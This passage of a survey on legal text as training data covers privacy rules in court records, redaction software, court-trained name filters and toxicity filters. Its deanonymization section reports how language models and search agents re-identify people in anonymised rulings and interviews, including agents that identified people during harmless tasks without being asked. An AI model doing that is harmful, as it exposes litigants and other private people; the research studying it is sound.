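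Recent models can also mix up several countries' rules even after learning them. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes situations without naming a country and works out the result under Chinese, Californian and German law. In one, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the teenager may cancel it, and in Germany a legal representative must consent beforehand or approve it later. Some of the 6,149 questions ask for the answer in one named place. Others list conclusions and ask the model to match each place to the correct one.

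| Model | One place at a time | All three matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 27.6% |

The scores in the first column are nearly perfect partly because Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which three models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed on the answer. The matching scores may exaggerate how much models confuse the three places. GPT-5.6 matched each place correctly about half the time and all three 43.7% of the time, so it was usually entirely right or entirely wrong. Trouble with the answer format could cause that pattern. Llama's errors look more like real confusion, because it matched 78% of the Californian conclusions correctly but only 42% of the Chinese ones.

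### One blend or many places

A model trained on pooled legal text learns some blend of the world's norms, even if nobody intended it to. The proportions depend on which courts and governments publish the most, and about half of MultiLegalPile comes from the United States. Where countries agree, as they do about the hospital clerk, the blend does little harm and gives the model a sensible answer when the user's location is unknown.

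Where legal systems disagree, a blend of their rules can be wrong in all of them. If a workmate overhears a patient's diagnosis in the canteen and repeats it to the boss, the patient would probably have no claim for disclosure of private facts in most American states, because that tort requires telling the public or a large group. In France the workmate would probably infringe the right to private life in article 9 of the Civil Code. Kolt and colleagues' main argument for using law is that a political community made it through procedures its members accept. That argument is weaker for a compromise between the American and French rules, because no legislature or court would have made it.

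The alternative is to tie the norms to a jurisdiction, which Kolt and colleagues treat as a decision designers have to make. The applicable law might be the law where the system operates, where its servers are, or where its developer, its user or the people it affects are located. It is also unsettled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could draw on the principles of conflict of laws, the legal field that deals with such questions, along with location data and any contract that names a governing law.

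Suppose a manager in Texas asks an AI assistant to find out why an employee in Lyon is off sick. The assistant's developer is in California and its servers are in Ireland. The manager's location suggests Texas law, but the employee has the most to lose and is in France, where the employee's hospital must follow French and EU rules. A system that considered only its user's location would make a poor choice of law. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that third parties complicate this choice, but they do not rank the possible jurisdictions.

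Tying norms to a place also requires good data about every place, and the models of late 2024 did not provide that to tenants in Sydney. A designer could combine the two approaches by training the model on pooled text to learn how legal rules and exceptions generally work, then giving it the local provision when it needs one. Kolt and colleagues propose databases of each jurisdiction's law that a system can search for such provisions. In the CrossLex tests, searching for the relevant law improved some answers but only slightly raised the score that also counted citations. Fine-tuning small models on the benchmark's own questions raised that score much more, perhaps because those questions show the same facts under different laws.

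Either way, the system has to know where the user is. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models answer people's questions, marks an answer down if it treats American agencies or employment rules as universal when the question names no country. An answer avoids the penalty if it states prominently that the information is American or prompts the user to check local rules. Wang and Suresh suggest that the model ask for the location when the rules depend on it, but note that repeated questions could burden newcomers who do not yet know a country's institutions. If the model answers before it knows the location, they suggest that it start by naming the country it has assumed.

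## How courts keep personal details out of public records

The patient whose diagnosis the clerk revealed could expose it further by suing the hospital. In an American court, the complaint that opens a lawsuit is a public record, and it would normally include the patient's name and diagnosis. HIPAA does not bind courts, which have their own rules about which personal details the public may see. These rules largely determine which details end up in a legal corpus.

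### What American federal courts cut

Rule 5.2 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure took effect in December 2007, after Congress told the courts to put their files online. Anyone who files a document in a civil case may normally include only the last four digits of a Social Security, taxpayer or bank account number, only the year of a person's birth, and only a child's initials. A parallel rule for criminal cases also reduces home addresses to city and state. Adults' names, employers and illnesses remain in the files, as do street addresses in civil cases. The official notes on PACER warn that any other personal information will go online unless a judge protects it, and urge lawyers to tell their clients so.

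The person filing a document must redact the personal details, and court clerks don't have to check. People who file their own details without redacting them give up the protection. The rule exempts agency and state court records, and some petitions that prisoners write without a lawyer.

Social Security and immigration files contain so much medical and family detail that the rule restricts online access to them. Only the parties and their lawyers can read the full file online. Everyone else has to go to the courthouse to read it, but can read the judges' decisions online.

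The rule will probably become stricter. The Judicial Conference's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) would remove Social Security numbers completely, because even partial numbers help identity thieves. Until 2011 the first five digits depended on where and roughly when the government issued the number, so the last four, which the current rule leaves visible, are the hardest to guess. The draft would also replace children's initials with pseudonyms, after the US Department of Justice reported that people who sexually exploit children sometimes follow court filings to identify victims. The public can comment until February 2027, and the changes could take effect in December 2028 at the earliest.

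### Sealing and pseudonyms

A judge can also seal a document, which closes it to the public. Rule 5.2 permits this but sets no standard for when it is justified. Following earlier decisions, judges presume that court records are open and expect anyone who wants secrecy to give specific reasons. The federal rules committees have been considering a national standard.

Alternatively, a judge may let someone sue under a stand-in name such as Jane Doe. A test that two federal appeals courts share, which the Judicial Conference quotes, reserves this for exceptional cases of three kinds:

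- The matter is highly sensitive and personal.
- The person faces a real danger of physical harm.
- Disclosing the name would itself cause the injury that the lawsuit is about.

Embarrassment alone is not enough to let someone sue anonymously. In *Doe v. Frank* (1992), one of the cases behind this test, a postal worker who had sued over alcoholism had to use his real name. Other appeals courts weigh longer lists of factors. The federal appeals court in New York uses ten factors, including the person's age, the risk of retaliation, whether the person has kept the matter confidential, and whether anonymity would be unfair to the other side.

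The hospital patient has a fair argument under the third heading, since a public complaint would repeat the disclosure to a much larger audience. The outcome would probably depend on the diagnosis. Henderson and colleagues note that judges usually allow pseudonyms in sexual assault cases, but that courts apply the standards inconsistently.

### How other countries treat names

Henderson and colleagues compared privacy rules across jurisdictions when they built Pile of Law. The table gives their findings for courts as of 2022.

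| Courts | Adults in civil cases | Adults in criminal cases | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Named | Named | Names cut from civil cases; criminal records confidential |
| Canada | Named, with rare sealed cases | Named; records may be sealed after good behaviour | Criminal records confidential |
| China | Named, except in certain kinds of case | Named since 2016 | Criminal records not disclosed |
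| Germany | All identifying details removed | Confidential some years after the sentence ends | No public access to criminal records |

Some of these entries need qualifying. The German entry for adults in criminal cases describes the national register of convictions, but German courts remove names from the criminal judgments they publish, however recent the conviction. In Canada, the press may name a young offender who receives an adult sentence. Canada's Supreme Court also tightened the test for secrecy in *Sherman Estate v. Donovan* (2021), in which the trustees of a murdered billionaire couple tried and failed to keep the estate files sealed. Anyone who asks for secrecy must now show a serious risk to an important public interest, and privacy counts only if disclosure would expose information intimate enough to threaten a person's dignity.

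China's 2016 rules are more protective than they appear in the table. Courts must mask the names of crime victims and witnesses, and of parties to family and inheritance disputes, usually by keeping the surname and replacing the given name with a placeholder character. They must also delete home addresses, identity numbers, bank details and health information.

Since July 2018, the EU's Court of Justice has replaced the names of private individuals in cases that national courts refer to it. Since 2023 it has used a computer program to invent names for many of these cases, so that lawyers can cite them by name. Irish courts still name most litigants, although *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) states that the GDPR made anonymisation of rulings mandatory across the EU. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, also names applicants unless they ask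 for anonymity and give reasons.

Courts in all these countries protect children's identities, and none normally publishes full birth dates, account numbers or identity numbers. Publishing them does little to help the public judge a court's work and can cause real harm. Postal code, sex and full date of birth together uniquely identify about 87% of Americans, according to a 2000 estimate cited in *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026).

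The main disagreement is over naming adults. American and Canadian judges treat names as part of what the public needs to check on the courts. German law gives more weight to a person's chance to move on after a case. In the *Lebach* decision of 1973, Germany's Constitutional Court stopped a television film about a notorious murder because it would have named and portrayed an accomplice who was due to leave prison soon.

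The German approach may reduce the amount of text available for a corpus. Nyffenegger and colleagues cite an estimate that German courts were publishing barely 1% of their rulings in 2021, and suggest that fear of liability for poor anonymisation is part of the reason.

### Redaction by hand and by software

Because American filers redact their own documents, the courts measure afterwards how well the system works. A Judicial Conference report to Congress (2026) summarised several studies by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. About one in a thousand of 4.7 million PACER documents contained a full Social Security number. The rules appeared to permit 28% of the 22,391 numbers found, either through an exemption or because the people concerned had filed their own. About half the affected documents were financial records attached to filings, such as tax forms and bank statements.

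At least 0.13% of civil documents contained a child's full name, and about half of them broke the rules. Home addresses appeared in 2.7% of a sample of 10,000 criminal documents, and 63% of those addresses broke the rules.

These rates are low, but a corpus of a million filings with the same error rate would include about a thousand documents with a full Social Security number. A developer can find most of these by searching for nine digits in the usual pattern. Names are harder to search for, and judges leave many in. Since 2018 the judiciary has recommended that decisions in Social Security and immigration cases give only a person's first name and last initial. The Federal Judicial Center checked almost 25,000 documents from such cases and found full names in over two-thirds of trial courts' Social Security documents, over 90% of their civil immigration documents, and over 95% of appeals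 courts' documents.

Staff at Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court remove names and other identifying details from its rulings before they are published. Software suggests which words to mask, using search patterns and a small language model, and a person decides. Nyffenegger and colleagues report that training the model on legal text raised the share of necessary masks it suggested from 83% to 93%, which leaves 7% for staff to find.

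Software built for one setting can also work poorly in another. Henderson and colleagues searched disability decisions by two American agencies with a tool that looks for information protected by HIPAA, although HIPAA binds neither agency. The tool flagged nearly every decision, usually for containing dates. It found a doctor's name in about 26% of the Department of Labor's decisions but 0.36% of the veterans' appeals. They suggest that the Labor Department names doctors because fraud by doctors is more common in its programme. A developer who used the tool to remove protected information from the whole corpus would erase this difference between the agencies.

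### Recovering the names

Removing names leaves quasi-identifiers, such as a job, a town or a year of birth, which don't identify a person alone but may do so together. In Switzerland, at least 18 people have asked to change their names after the public learned who they were despite anonymisation. Nyffenegger and colleagues attribute these identifications to careless media coverage. Researchers had already identified companies in Swiss rulings by matching drug names or public contract reference numbers against open databases.

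Nyffenegger and colleagues tested whether language models could identify people in anonymized court rulings. They took 7,673 rulings that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court issued in 2019 and asked several models to name the anonymized person. Only the court could check the guesses. Two small models trained on legal text both identified the same person and no one else. GPT-4, which the researchers tried on the 50 most promising rulings, declined to guess.

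The researchers then chose seven rulings that they had already matched to people by hand, using newspaper reports. This time a search tool gave GPT-4 passages from about 1,700 articles, of which roughly 700 concerned the seven cases. GPT-4 identified five of the seven people, though it gave the full name only once. The two it missed were the ones human readers had found easiest to identify. The test favoured the attacker, because the researchers had collected many of the articles by searching for names they already knew.

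Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights are better for testing because they usually contain the real names, so researchers can check every guess. The Text Anonymization Benchmark consists of 1,268 of the court's cases in which people marked names and quasi-identifiers for removal. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) had models fill in the removed text in 127 of these cases, with varying amounts of background text to consult. The table shows how often the better of their two models restored the exact words.

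| Background text | Names and other direct identifiers | Quasi-identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.9% |
| Court summaries, reports and similar | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| The same, plus other full judgments | 0.8% | 15.4% |
| The same, plus the original judgment | 28.6% | 68.9% |

Charpentier and Lison also had a model rank the 127 people by how well each fitted a masked judgment. Before any blanks were filled, the right person was among its top ten 28% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. With the original judgment available, the figure rose to 61%. They conclude that naming someone remains difficult unless the attacker has the original or a short list of candidates. A short list is easy to make in some disputes, because, for example, few people will have left the same employer in the same month after an illness.

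An attacker who has the originals can often match a masked document to its source by searching for a phrase. Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, indexed 13,759 judgments of the same court and found that 93% of eight-word phrases occurred in only one judgment. Asking a language model to reword a whole document left about 60% of the rare phrases in place. When they gave the model a list of the rare phrases to rewrite, almost none remained. Even then, software that compares documents by meaning usually ranked the original first. To prevent that, they would have had to remove about half the words, which makes a judgment barely readable.

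### Models that can search the web

Nyffenegger and colleagues used models from 2023 and earlier. Since then, models that can search the web on their own have made identification much easier. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models to link 6 of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to particular published works. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes agents that search for and find the person behind an anonymised online profile. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents very sparse records of people's film ratings. The agents identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. Some of their agents also identified people during harmless tasks without being asked.

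Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages, removed the names, and asked 15 combinations of models and settings to identify the people. The best five got 47% to 48% right. Three models that anyone can download identified 15% to 28% without searching, so they must have relied on what they had learned in training. Masking more names and places helped little. In a sample of interviews that models could identify, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% after masking.

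Telling the models to protect privacy reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had found it while searching.

None of these experiments used court decisions, and Wen and Li chose people who had described themselves publicly online. When they tried the 1,250 real interviews that Li's sample came from, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Most litigants probably resemble these interviewees more closely, but some have been in the news, and a court decision often contains more dates, places and events than an interview about someone's job. The single success in 7,673 Swiss rulings is therefore weak reassurance about current models.

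### How well court rules suit training data

Court rules govern one filing at a time. Suppose the patient sues as Jane Doe, and the decision mentions the hospital, the ward and the month her employer dismissed her. A separate ruling on unemployment benefits names a woman the same employer dismissed that month. Both documents comply with the rules, but anyone who reads them together knows who was on the oncology ward. A researcher once needed luck or patience to find the second document, but a search agent could find it in minutes. Cleaning the training data would not prevent this, because the agent would read both documents online.

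Courts also rely on the inconvenience of reaching records to protect people, and a downloadable corpus removes that inconvenience. Immigration files are open to anyone who visits the courthouse. CanLII, the free Canadian service, prevents search engines from indexing its decisions, so a search for a neighbour's name does not bring up a divorce. Around 2013 a Romanian website, Globe24h, copied Canadian decisions, let search engines index them, and charged people for quick removal. In 2017 a Canadian federal court ruled that this broke privacy law, even though every decision was already public. In terms of Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, the information had moved to a setting with different norms. Putting decisions in a training set also moves the information to a new setting, though a developer has a better reason for doing so than Globe24h did.

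Courts can also protect personal details after a record becomes public, by sealing the file or correcting a careless redaction. Datasets and models made before then may still reveal the details.

Henderson and colleagues propose that developers follow the American court rules as a minimum. Doing so would have been an improvement in 2022, when none of the five major pretraining projects they examined filtered out personal information. The rules that all these countries share suit training data well, because birth dates and account numbers are easy to find and a model learns nothing about conduct from them. Henderson and colleagues also note that American courts remove birth dates even when the dates are public elsewhere, so a developer cannot justify keeping them merely because they were on a website.

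The American practice of publishing adults' names suits training data less well. Courts publish names so that the public can see who received justice and how, but a model learning when a hospital may disclose a diagnosis does not need to know whose diagnosis it was. Replacing private litigants' names with invented ones, as the EU's Court of Justice does, would lose little information about the norm. Some names would have to stay, because American lawyers identify decisions by the parties' names, and renaming the defendant in *Payne v. Tennessee* would break thousands of citations. Judges and officials should normally keep their names too. For the remaining cases, developers could follow judges' own decisions about when to use a pseudonym, which researchers have trained classifiers to predict.

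Invented names would stop a model from casually repeating a litigant's medical history, but someone determined could still identify the litigant. Preventing that would mean removing the ward, the employer and the date of the dismissal, which a court may need to decide whether the hospital did wrong.

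## Training a filter on courts' choices about names

When a court or agency publishes a decision, it chooses whether to print a person's name. Henderson and colleagues proposed that developers use these choices as training labels. A developer would collect decisions, record whether each one names the person or uses initials or a stand-in such as Jane Doe, blank out the name, and train a model to predict the choice from the remaining text. The model could then take a page from any source and estimate whether a court would have printed the name. Developers don't have to write the rule down, which helps when the rule is a list of ten factors that judges weigh differently.

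Ordinary redaction software removes any names it finds, along with digits arranged like an account number. In the patient's lawsuit against the hospital, it would remove the names of the patient, the judge and the parties in every case the judge cites. A filter that had learned from courts should hide only the patient's name.

### Initials in immigration appeals

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Department of Justice, reviews immigration judges' rulings and publishes some of its decisions as precedents. Some give the applicant's full name and others only initials, as in *Matter of M-E-V-G-*. According to the department's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Board of Immigration Appeals (BIA) Decision Repositories* (2025), the agency may use pseudonyms to protect vulnerable people or prevent unwarranted intrusions on privacy.

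Henderson and colleagues turned these decisions into training data in four steps:

1. They split each decision into paragraphs.
2. They blanked out every reference to the applicant, including words such as "respondent".
3. A program read the title of the decision, and every paragraph received the label "pseudonym" or "no pseudonym" accordingly.
4. They trained DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's BERT language model, on three-quarters of the data and tested it on the rest.

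The model reached an F1 score of about 80%. F1 combines the share of predicted pseudonyms that were correct with the share of actual pseudonyms that the model found. Accuracy alone would overstate the model's performance, because most of the paragraphs come from decisions that print the name. Someone later trained a smaller model on the same data and published it as *bert_uncased_L-4_H-512_A-8-finetuned-eoir_privacy*. It classified 92% of the paragraphs correctly, with an F1 of 81%. If that F1 refers to pseudonyms, only 18% to 26% of the paragraphs must have had the pseudonym label, so always predicting a full name would be right at least 74% of the time.

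The 80% may also be somewhat too high. Henderson and colleagues do not say whether they kept all the paragraphs of a decision together when they split the data. If they did not, the model could have recognised a test case from paragraphs it had seen in training.

To find out what affected the predictions, the researchers took short biographies from the web, removed the names and pronouns, and added an opening sentence that described the person as seeking asylum, having experienced torture, or having committed a violent or a non-violent crime. Mentions of asylum or torture made the model more likely to predict a pseudonym, and mentions of crime made it less likely. The results for asylum and torture are consistent with federal regulations, which prevent officials from disclosing information about such claims. The match is looser for crime, because the regulations allow disclosure when a criminal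 proceeding is involved but do not direct the board to name applicants with criminal records.

Biographies are very different from immigration decisions, so this is some evidence that the pattern carries over to other text. But the added sentences contained the same vocabulary the model had learned from. A biography of a lawyer who represents torture survivors might well have produced the same prediction, and the researchers did not test one.

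They also searched for individual words associated with pseudonyms, allowing for the year of each decision because the board's practice had changed. They took the 100 strongest terms, dropped those that appeared in only one case, and sorted the rest by hand. Many of these concerned asylum. "Money", for example, always referred to extortion threats in the applicant's home country. Others concerned immigration status, criminal proceedings, or whether someone was mentally competent to stand trial.

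The list also included general legal wording with no evident bearing on privacy. Henderson and colleagues took this as a sign of confounding, meaning that some words occur alongside pseudonyms without being the reason for them. Their labeling method probably contributed. The board decides once per case whether to use a pseudonym, but every paragraph gets the same label, so a routine paragraph about filing deadlines becomes an example of text that calls for a pseudonym if the applicant sought asylum. Some terms also fit badly with the biography test, in which sentences about crime had made a pseudonym less likely. "Building" and "occupied", which came from discussions of burglary, were associated with pseudonyms. A few unusual decisions could explain such words.

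In *eoir_privacy*, the notes published with their data, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) list the immigration judges as the annotators, warn that the data contain those judges' biases, and advise developers to look for other sources too. The data are also limited in subject matter. The hospital patient has not sought asylum or survived torture, so a filter trained on the board's decisions would probably leave the patient's name next to the diagnosis.

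### Jane Doe in civil cases

American judges allow pseudonyms in civil cases for a much wider range of reasons than the immigration board does. Henderson and colleagues tested whether a model had learned this practice from legal text alone, and did not train a classifier for these cases.

They collected about 500 paragraphs containing "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe" from court opinions they had held back from training. For each, they made 100 alternatives by replacing the pseudonym with an ordinary name, drawn according to how common it was in the 1990 US census. They then compared PoL-BERT, the model they had pretrained on Pile of Law, with a standard BERT model of similar size. BERT models learn to predict hidden words, so a researcher can score a passage by hiding each word in turn and adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the correct words. A higher total means the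 passage fits the model's predictions better.

PoL-BERT favored the Jane Doe versions over those with ordinary names by about 3 points more than the standard model did. If the score uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 3 points correspond to a factor of about 20. PoL-BERT also slightly favored Jane Doe in the web biographies, where nobody uses a pseudonym, but its preference remained stronger than the standard model's after the researchers adjusted for this.

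The biographies are a weak control, however, because they differ from court opinions in almost every way. PoL-BERT may have learned only that Jane Doe is a common name in opinions. A test of whether it learned when judges allow a pseudonym would need to include opinions in which people sued under their real names. If the model favoured Jane Doe as strongly in a dispute over a roofing contract as in a sexual assault case, it would have learned very little about privacy.

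Henderson and colleagues trained PoL-BERT on a sample of about 30GB, roughly an eighth of the collection, and ran out of computing time before it had gone through the sample once. They thought the model might be undertrained, so a better-trained one could do better on this test.

### Doctors' names at two agencies

In the third experiment, which also involved no training, software searched two agencies' disability decisions for HIPAA-protected information. It found doctors' names in about a quarter of the Labor Department's decisions and almost none of the veterans' appeals. The agencies were much more alike in other respects, such as the names of medical facilities, which the software found in 96% of the veterans' appeals and all of the Labor Department's decisions.

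Henderson and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the risk of fraud in the Labor Department's programme and partly to the veterans' board's reliance on doctors from the government's health service for veterans. Their list of each source's privacy rules suggests another explanation, since a regulation requires the veterans' board to remove all personal identifiers before it publishes a decision. If staff remove every name under that rule, they are not weighing whether the public needs to know who a particular doctor is. The software may also have missed names that one agency writes in an unusual way.

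The cause matters for a filter because a model trained on both sets could predict whether a doctor's name appears just from which agency wrote the decision. It would then be useless on a newspaper article about a negligent surgeon.

### From a prediction to a usable filter

Henderson and colleagues described the experiments as demonstrations to set a research agenda, and wrote that the learned filters would need more work before anyone used them on very different text. The models were very small by current standards. The researchers did not pretrain a model on text cleaned by any of these filters, so they could not measure whether filtering makes a model less likely to reveal private details or how much it reduces the model's knowledge.

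They did not filter Pile of Law this way either. They checked it for Social Security numbers, as CourtListener had already done for its own documents, and left in most other personal details. Some courts ask anyone who republishes their decisions to take care over accuracy, and the anonymisation software then available made too many mistakes to guarantee that accuracy. Removing every name would also have broken the references to older cases.

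A classifier like the immigration model only estimates whether a paragraph calls for a pseudonym. Other software has to find the names and replace them throughout the document, because hiding a name in one paragraph doesn't help if the next one includes it. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) reports that GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool that replaces names with pseudonyms, had a bug that made it fail when the language model proposed several pseudonyms for the same person.

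A convincing test would need two models trained identically, except that one was trained on filtered text. Researchers could then compare how often each repeats a private person's medical history and how well each answers questions about judges, officials and famous cases. The filter would have failed if it protected private people but left the model unable to answer questions such as who decided *Payne*.

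### Learning from a court's own redactions

A court that keeps both the original and redacted versions of its decisions can produce labels for individual words, which would be more useful than labels for whole paragraphs. *GiusBERTo* (Salierno, Bertè and colleagues, 2024) used such pairs from Italy's Court of Auditors, which hears disputes over public pensions and must remove personal details before it publishes a decision online.

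The researchers started with 434,738 documents. Software looked for near-identical texts, then used the decision number to match each original with its redacted copy. It compared the two word by word and marked a word as one to hide if the redacted copy replaced it with "OMISSIS" (omitted) or left it out. This produced labels for 122,237 documents. The method can mislabel words when the two versions fall out of alignment, because the software looked only ten words ahead for a match.

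The team then continued pretraining an Italian BERT model on the court's decisions and fine-tuned it on the labels. The labels distinguish people by their role. In one example, the court hides a pensioner's name, tax code and address but leaves their lawyer's name, tax code and email address visible.

Salierno and colleagues report that 85% of what the model hid was correct and that it found 92% of what it should have hidden. They also report 97% accuracy, but fewer than 1% of the words in the labelled documents needed hiding, so a model that hid nothing would have been over 99% accurate. A model with the first two scores would be right on about 99.8% of all words, not 97%, so the three scores probably come from different ways of counting.

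GiusBERTo is the closest thing to a working filter trained on a court's choices, but its purpose is to help the court redact its own decisions. Software at Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court has the same purpose. *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings* (2023) explains that "Zurich" must be removed when it is part of an insurance company's name but not when it means the city. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) lists further tools for Finnish and German court decisions and for international arbitration.

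The US immigration agency also keeps redacted and unredacted copies of the board's decisions in separate databases. Only government staff with a need to know can see the unredacted copies, so outside researchers cannot build similar pairs.

### How developers filter personal data now

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published a pretraining dataset cleaned with a filter trained on courts' choices about names. The usual method is still a regular expression, a search pattern for text of a particular shape, such as characters on either side of an @ sign. Kandpal and colleagues used this method for the Common Pile, and *Apertus* (2025) describes its use for a multilingual model with openly documented training data. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on Turkish models for legal work, has the longest list of items to mask. The table compares these lists with the rule for American federal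 civil filings.

| Text | What the developers or filers mask |
|---|---|
| Common Pile (Kandpal and colleagues) | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses |
| *Apertus* | Email addresses, IP addresses, IBANs (international bank account numbers) |
| *Mecellem Models* | Email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, national identity numbers, financial numbers |
| US federal civil filings | Most digits of Social Security, taxpayer and account numbers; day and month of birth; children's names |

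None of the three developers' lists includes names, and the Common Pile's list shares no items with the courts' list. Developers have mostly targeted contact details, which are plentiful on the web, while courts worry more about identity theft and children. SK Telecom, the Korean company behind the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), also uses an internal pipeline to mask personal information in the text it collects itself.

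Apertus's developers trained a classifier for each language to find toxic text in pretraining data, but they used only patterns to find personal data, citing the difficulty of processing hundreds of terabytes. Speed is a weaker reason to use only patterns on a legal corpus. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) timed several methods on a task that turns résumés into profiles. Patterns alone were fastest but missed every name that the software did not know in advance. A combination of patterns and a small language-processing model caught all the personal details in a median of 13.5 milliseconds. At that speed, one machine could process ten million documents, the size of Pile of Law, in about 37 hours. Court decisions would take longer because they are much longer than résumés, but a developer could use more than one machine.

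Names are harder to find in real case files than in résumés. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* tested software for race-blind charging, in which prosecutors decide whether to bring charges after reading a file with names and other clues to race removed. Microsoft's Presidio, which had caught everything in the résumé test, missed at least one name in 71.3% of cases. OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed at least one in 66.6%, and GABRIEL, working with GPT-5.4, in 22.8%. One missed name can be enough to identify someone, so a filter that perfectly predicted when a court would use a pseudonym would still protect few people if the software that finds the names performed this badly.

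Privacy Filter, which OpenAI (2026) released in April, shows that developers are willing to train filters on examples. OpenAI used public data and artificial examples, with a GPT-5 model labeling the public data that had no labels. None of the labels came from institutions like courts. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that models of all sizes repeat personal information, and it also offers new detectors for cleaning pretraining data.

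Human labellers would not easily replace the courts. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) marked up 200 documents, separating details that are always sensitive, such as passwords, from details whose sensitivity depends on context. When 85 people redacted a sample, they agreed with the researchers on 89.4% of the always-sensitive details but 47.7% of the context-dependent ones. Judges also disagree about pseudonyms, but someone with authority over the case has to decide, sometimes after hearing both sides.

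The same disagreement makes a court-trained filter hard to evaluate. Because people could not agree on the details that depend on context, Brynjólfsson and colleagues designed their score so that hiding these details normally earns no points and hiding them cleanly loses none. A filter that matched judges' choices about whom to name would therefore gain no points for doing so. On this test, Privacy Filter scored 0.58 out of 1 and the best group of large models averaged 0.71.

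## Offensive language in court records and toxicity filters

Suppose the clerk also called the patient a slur while telling the employer the diagnosis. A judge could face discipline for calling the patient that slur in court, but could quote it in the published decision as evidence of what the clerk said. Software that removes toxic text from training data needs to distinguish the insult from the quotation, but it often fails to.

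### What judges and lawyers may say

Rule 2.3 of the Indiana Code of Judicial Conduct (2018), which is typical of American rules, bars judges from showing prejudice in their work and requires them to hold the lawyers before them to the same standard. The official comment lists epithets, slurs, demeaning nicknames and jokes based on stereotypes as examples, and warns that even a facial expression can convey bias. The rule still allows legitimate references to race, sex and similar characteristics when they matter to the case. Henderson and colleagues point to similar rules in Canada and the United Kingdom, and note that most breaches happen in speech or off the bench, not in written opinions.

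Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who insults a person with a slur uses the word, and someone who reports the insult mentions it. Kennedy and Volokh (2020), in *Quoting Epithets in the Classroom and Beyond*, argue that the American legal system follows this distinction. They found more than 9,500 opinions since 2000 in the Westlaw database that spell out the most notorious slur for Black people. One common obscenity had appeared in over 10,000 opinions but only sixteen times in the print editions of 48 major newspapers.

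Judges rarely explain why they quote offensive language in full. In 2020, Colorado's Supreme Court wrote that it was reluctantly reproducing a slur "to give an uncensored account of the facts". Some judges disagree with the practice. ABA Journal's *The F-word is making more frequent appearances in appellate opinions* quotes Fred Biery, a federal trial judge in Texas who keeps obscenities out of his opinions.

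These rules stop open insults much better than prejudice expressed politely. Henderson and colleagues note that lawyers may feel obliged to rely on stereotypes when this helps a client, for example to convince an official that an asylum seeker is gay. Members of Congress, whose hearings are also in Pile of Law, are not bound by lawyers' rules.

### Why filters confuse quoting with using

According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), developers filter pretraining data in three main ways: they block certain web addresses, drop documents that contain listed words, or run a classifier, a model trained to label text as toxic or not. A word list cannot take context into account. For example, in one collection of historical newspapers, a listed insult for women always referred to a female dog or another animal.

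A classifier could in principle learn the difference between using a slur and quoting one, but its training examples are mostly short comments in which a slur usually is an insult, so the word itself becomes strong evidence of toxicity. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on replies that quote a hateful statement in order to rebut it. Perspective, a widely used Google service, wrongly flagged 20% of the replies on its toxicity score, while the Toxigen classifier flagged 24% and GPT-4 flagged 9%. The samples were small, so each figure could be off by five to ten percentage points.

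Some language models do much worse on short sentences that denounce hate speech by quoting it. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama 3 wrongly labelled 94% of these sentences as hateful, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%.

### Four filters on the Supreme Court

Henderson and colleagues ran four filters over sentences from US Supreme Court decisions. The filters were Perspective, Toxigen, and two open-source tools, profanity-check and Detoxify. Each gives a sentence a score from 0 to 1, which the researchers interpreted as the probability that the sentence is toxic.

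To compare the filters they used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of sentences on which the two agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree if each flagged sentences at random at its usual rate. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two filters each flag 5% of sentences. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, because both leave most sentences unflagged. If they agree on 92%, kappa is only 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16.

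Agreement between profanity-check and Perspective was very low for old decisions and higher for recent ones, so unfamiliar language explains part of the problem. It doesn't explain all of it, because in civil-rights cases the share of sentences that filters rated above 0.5 rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when the Court was dismantling official segregation. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, which ended segregation in public schools, Perspective gave about one sentence in forty a score of 0.535 or more. Henderson and colleagues think many opinions from these years quoted racist laws before striking them down.

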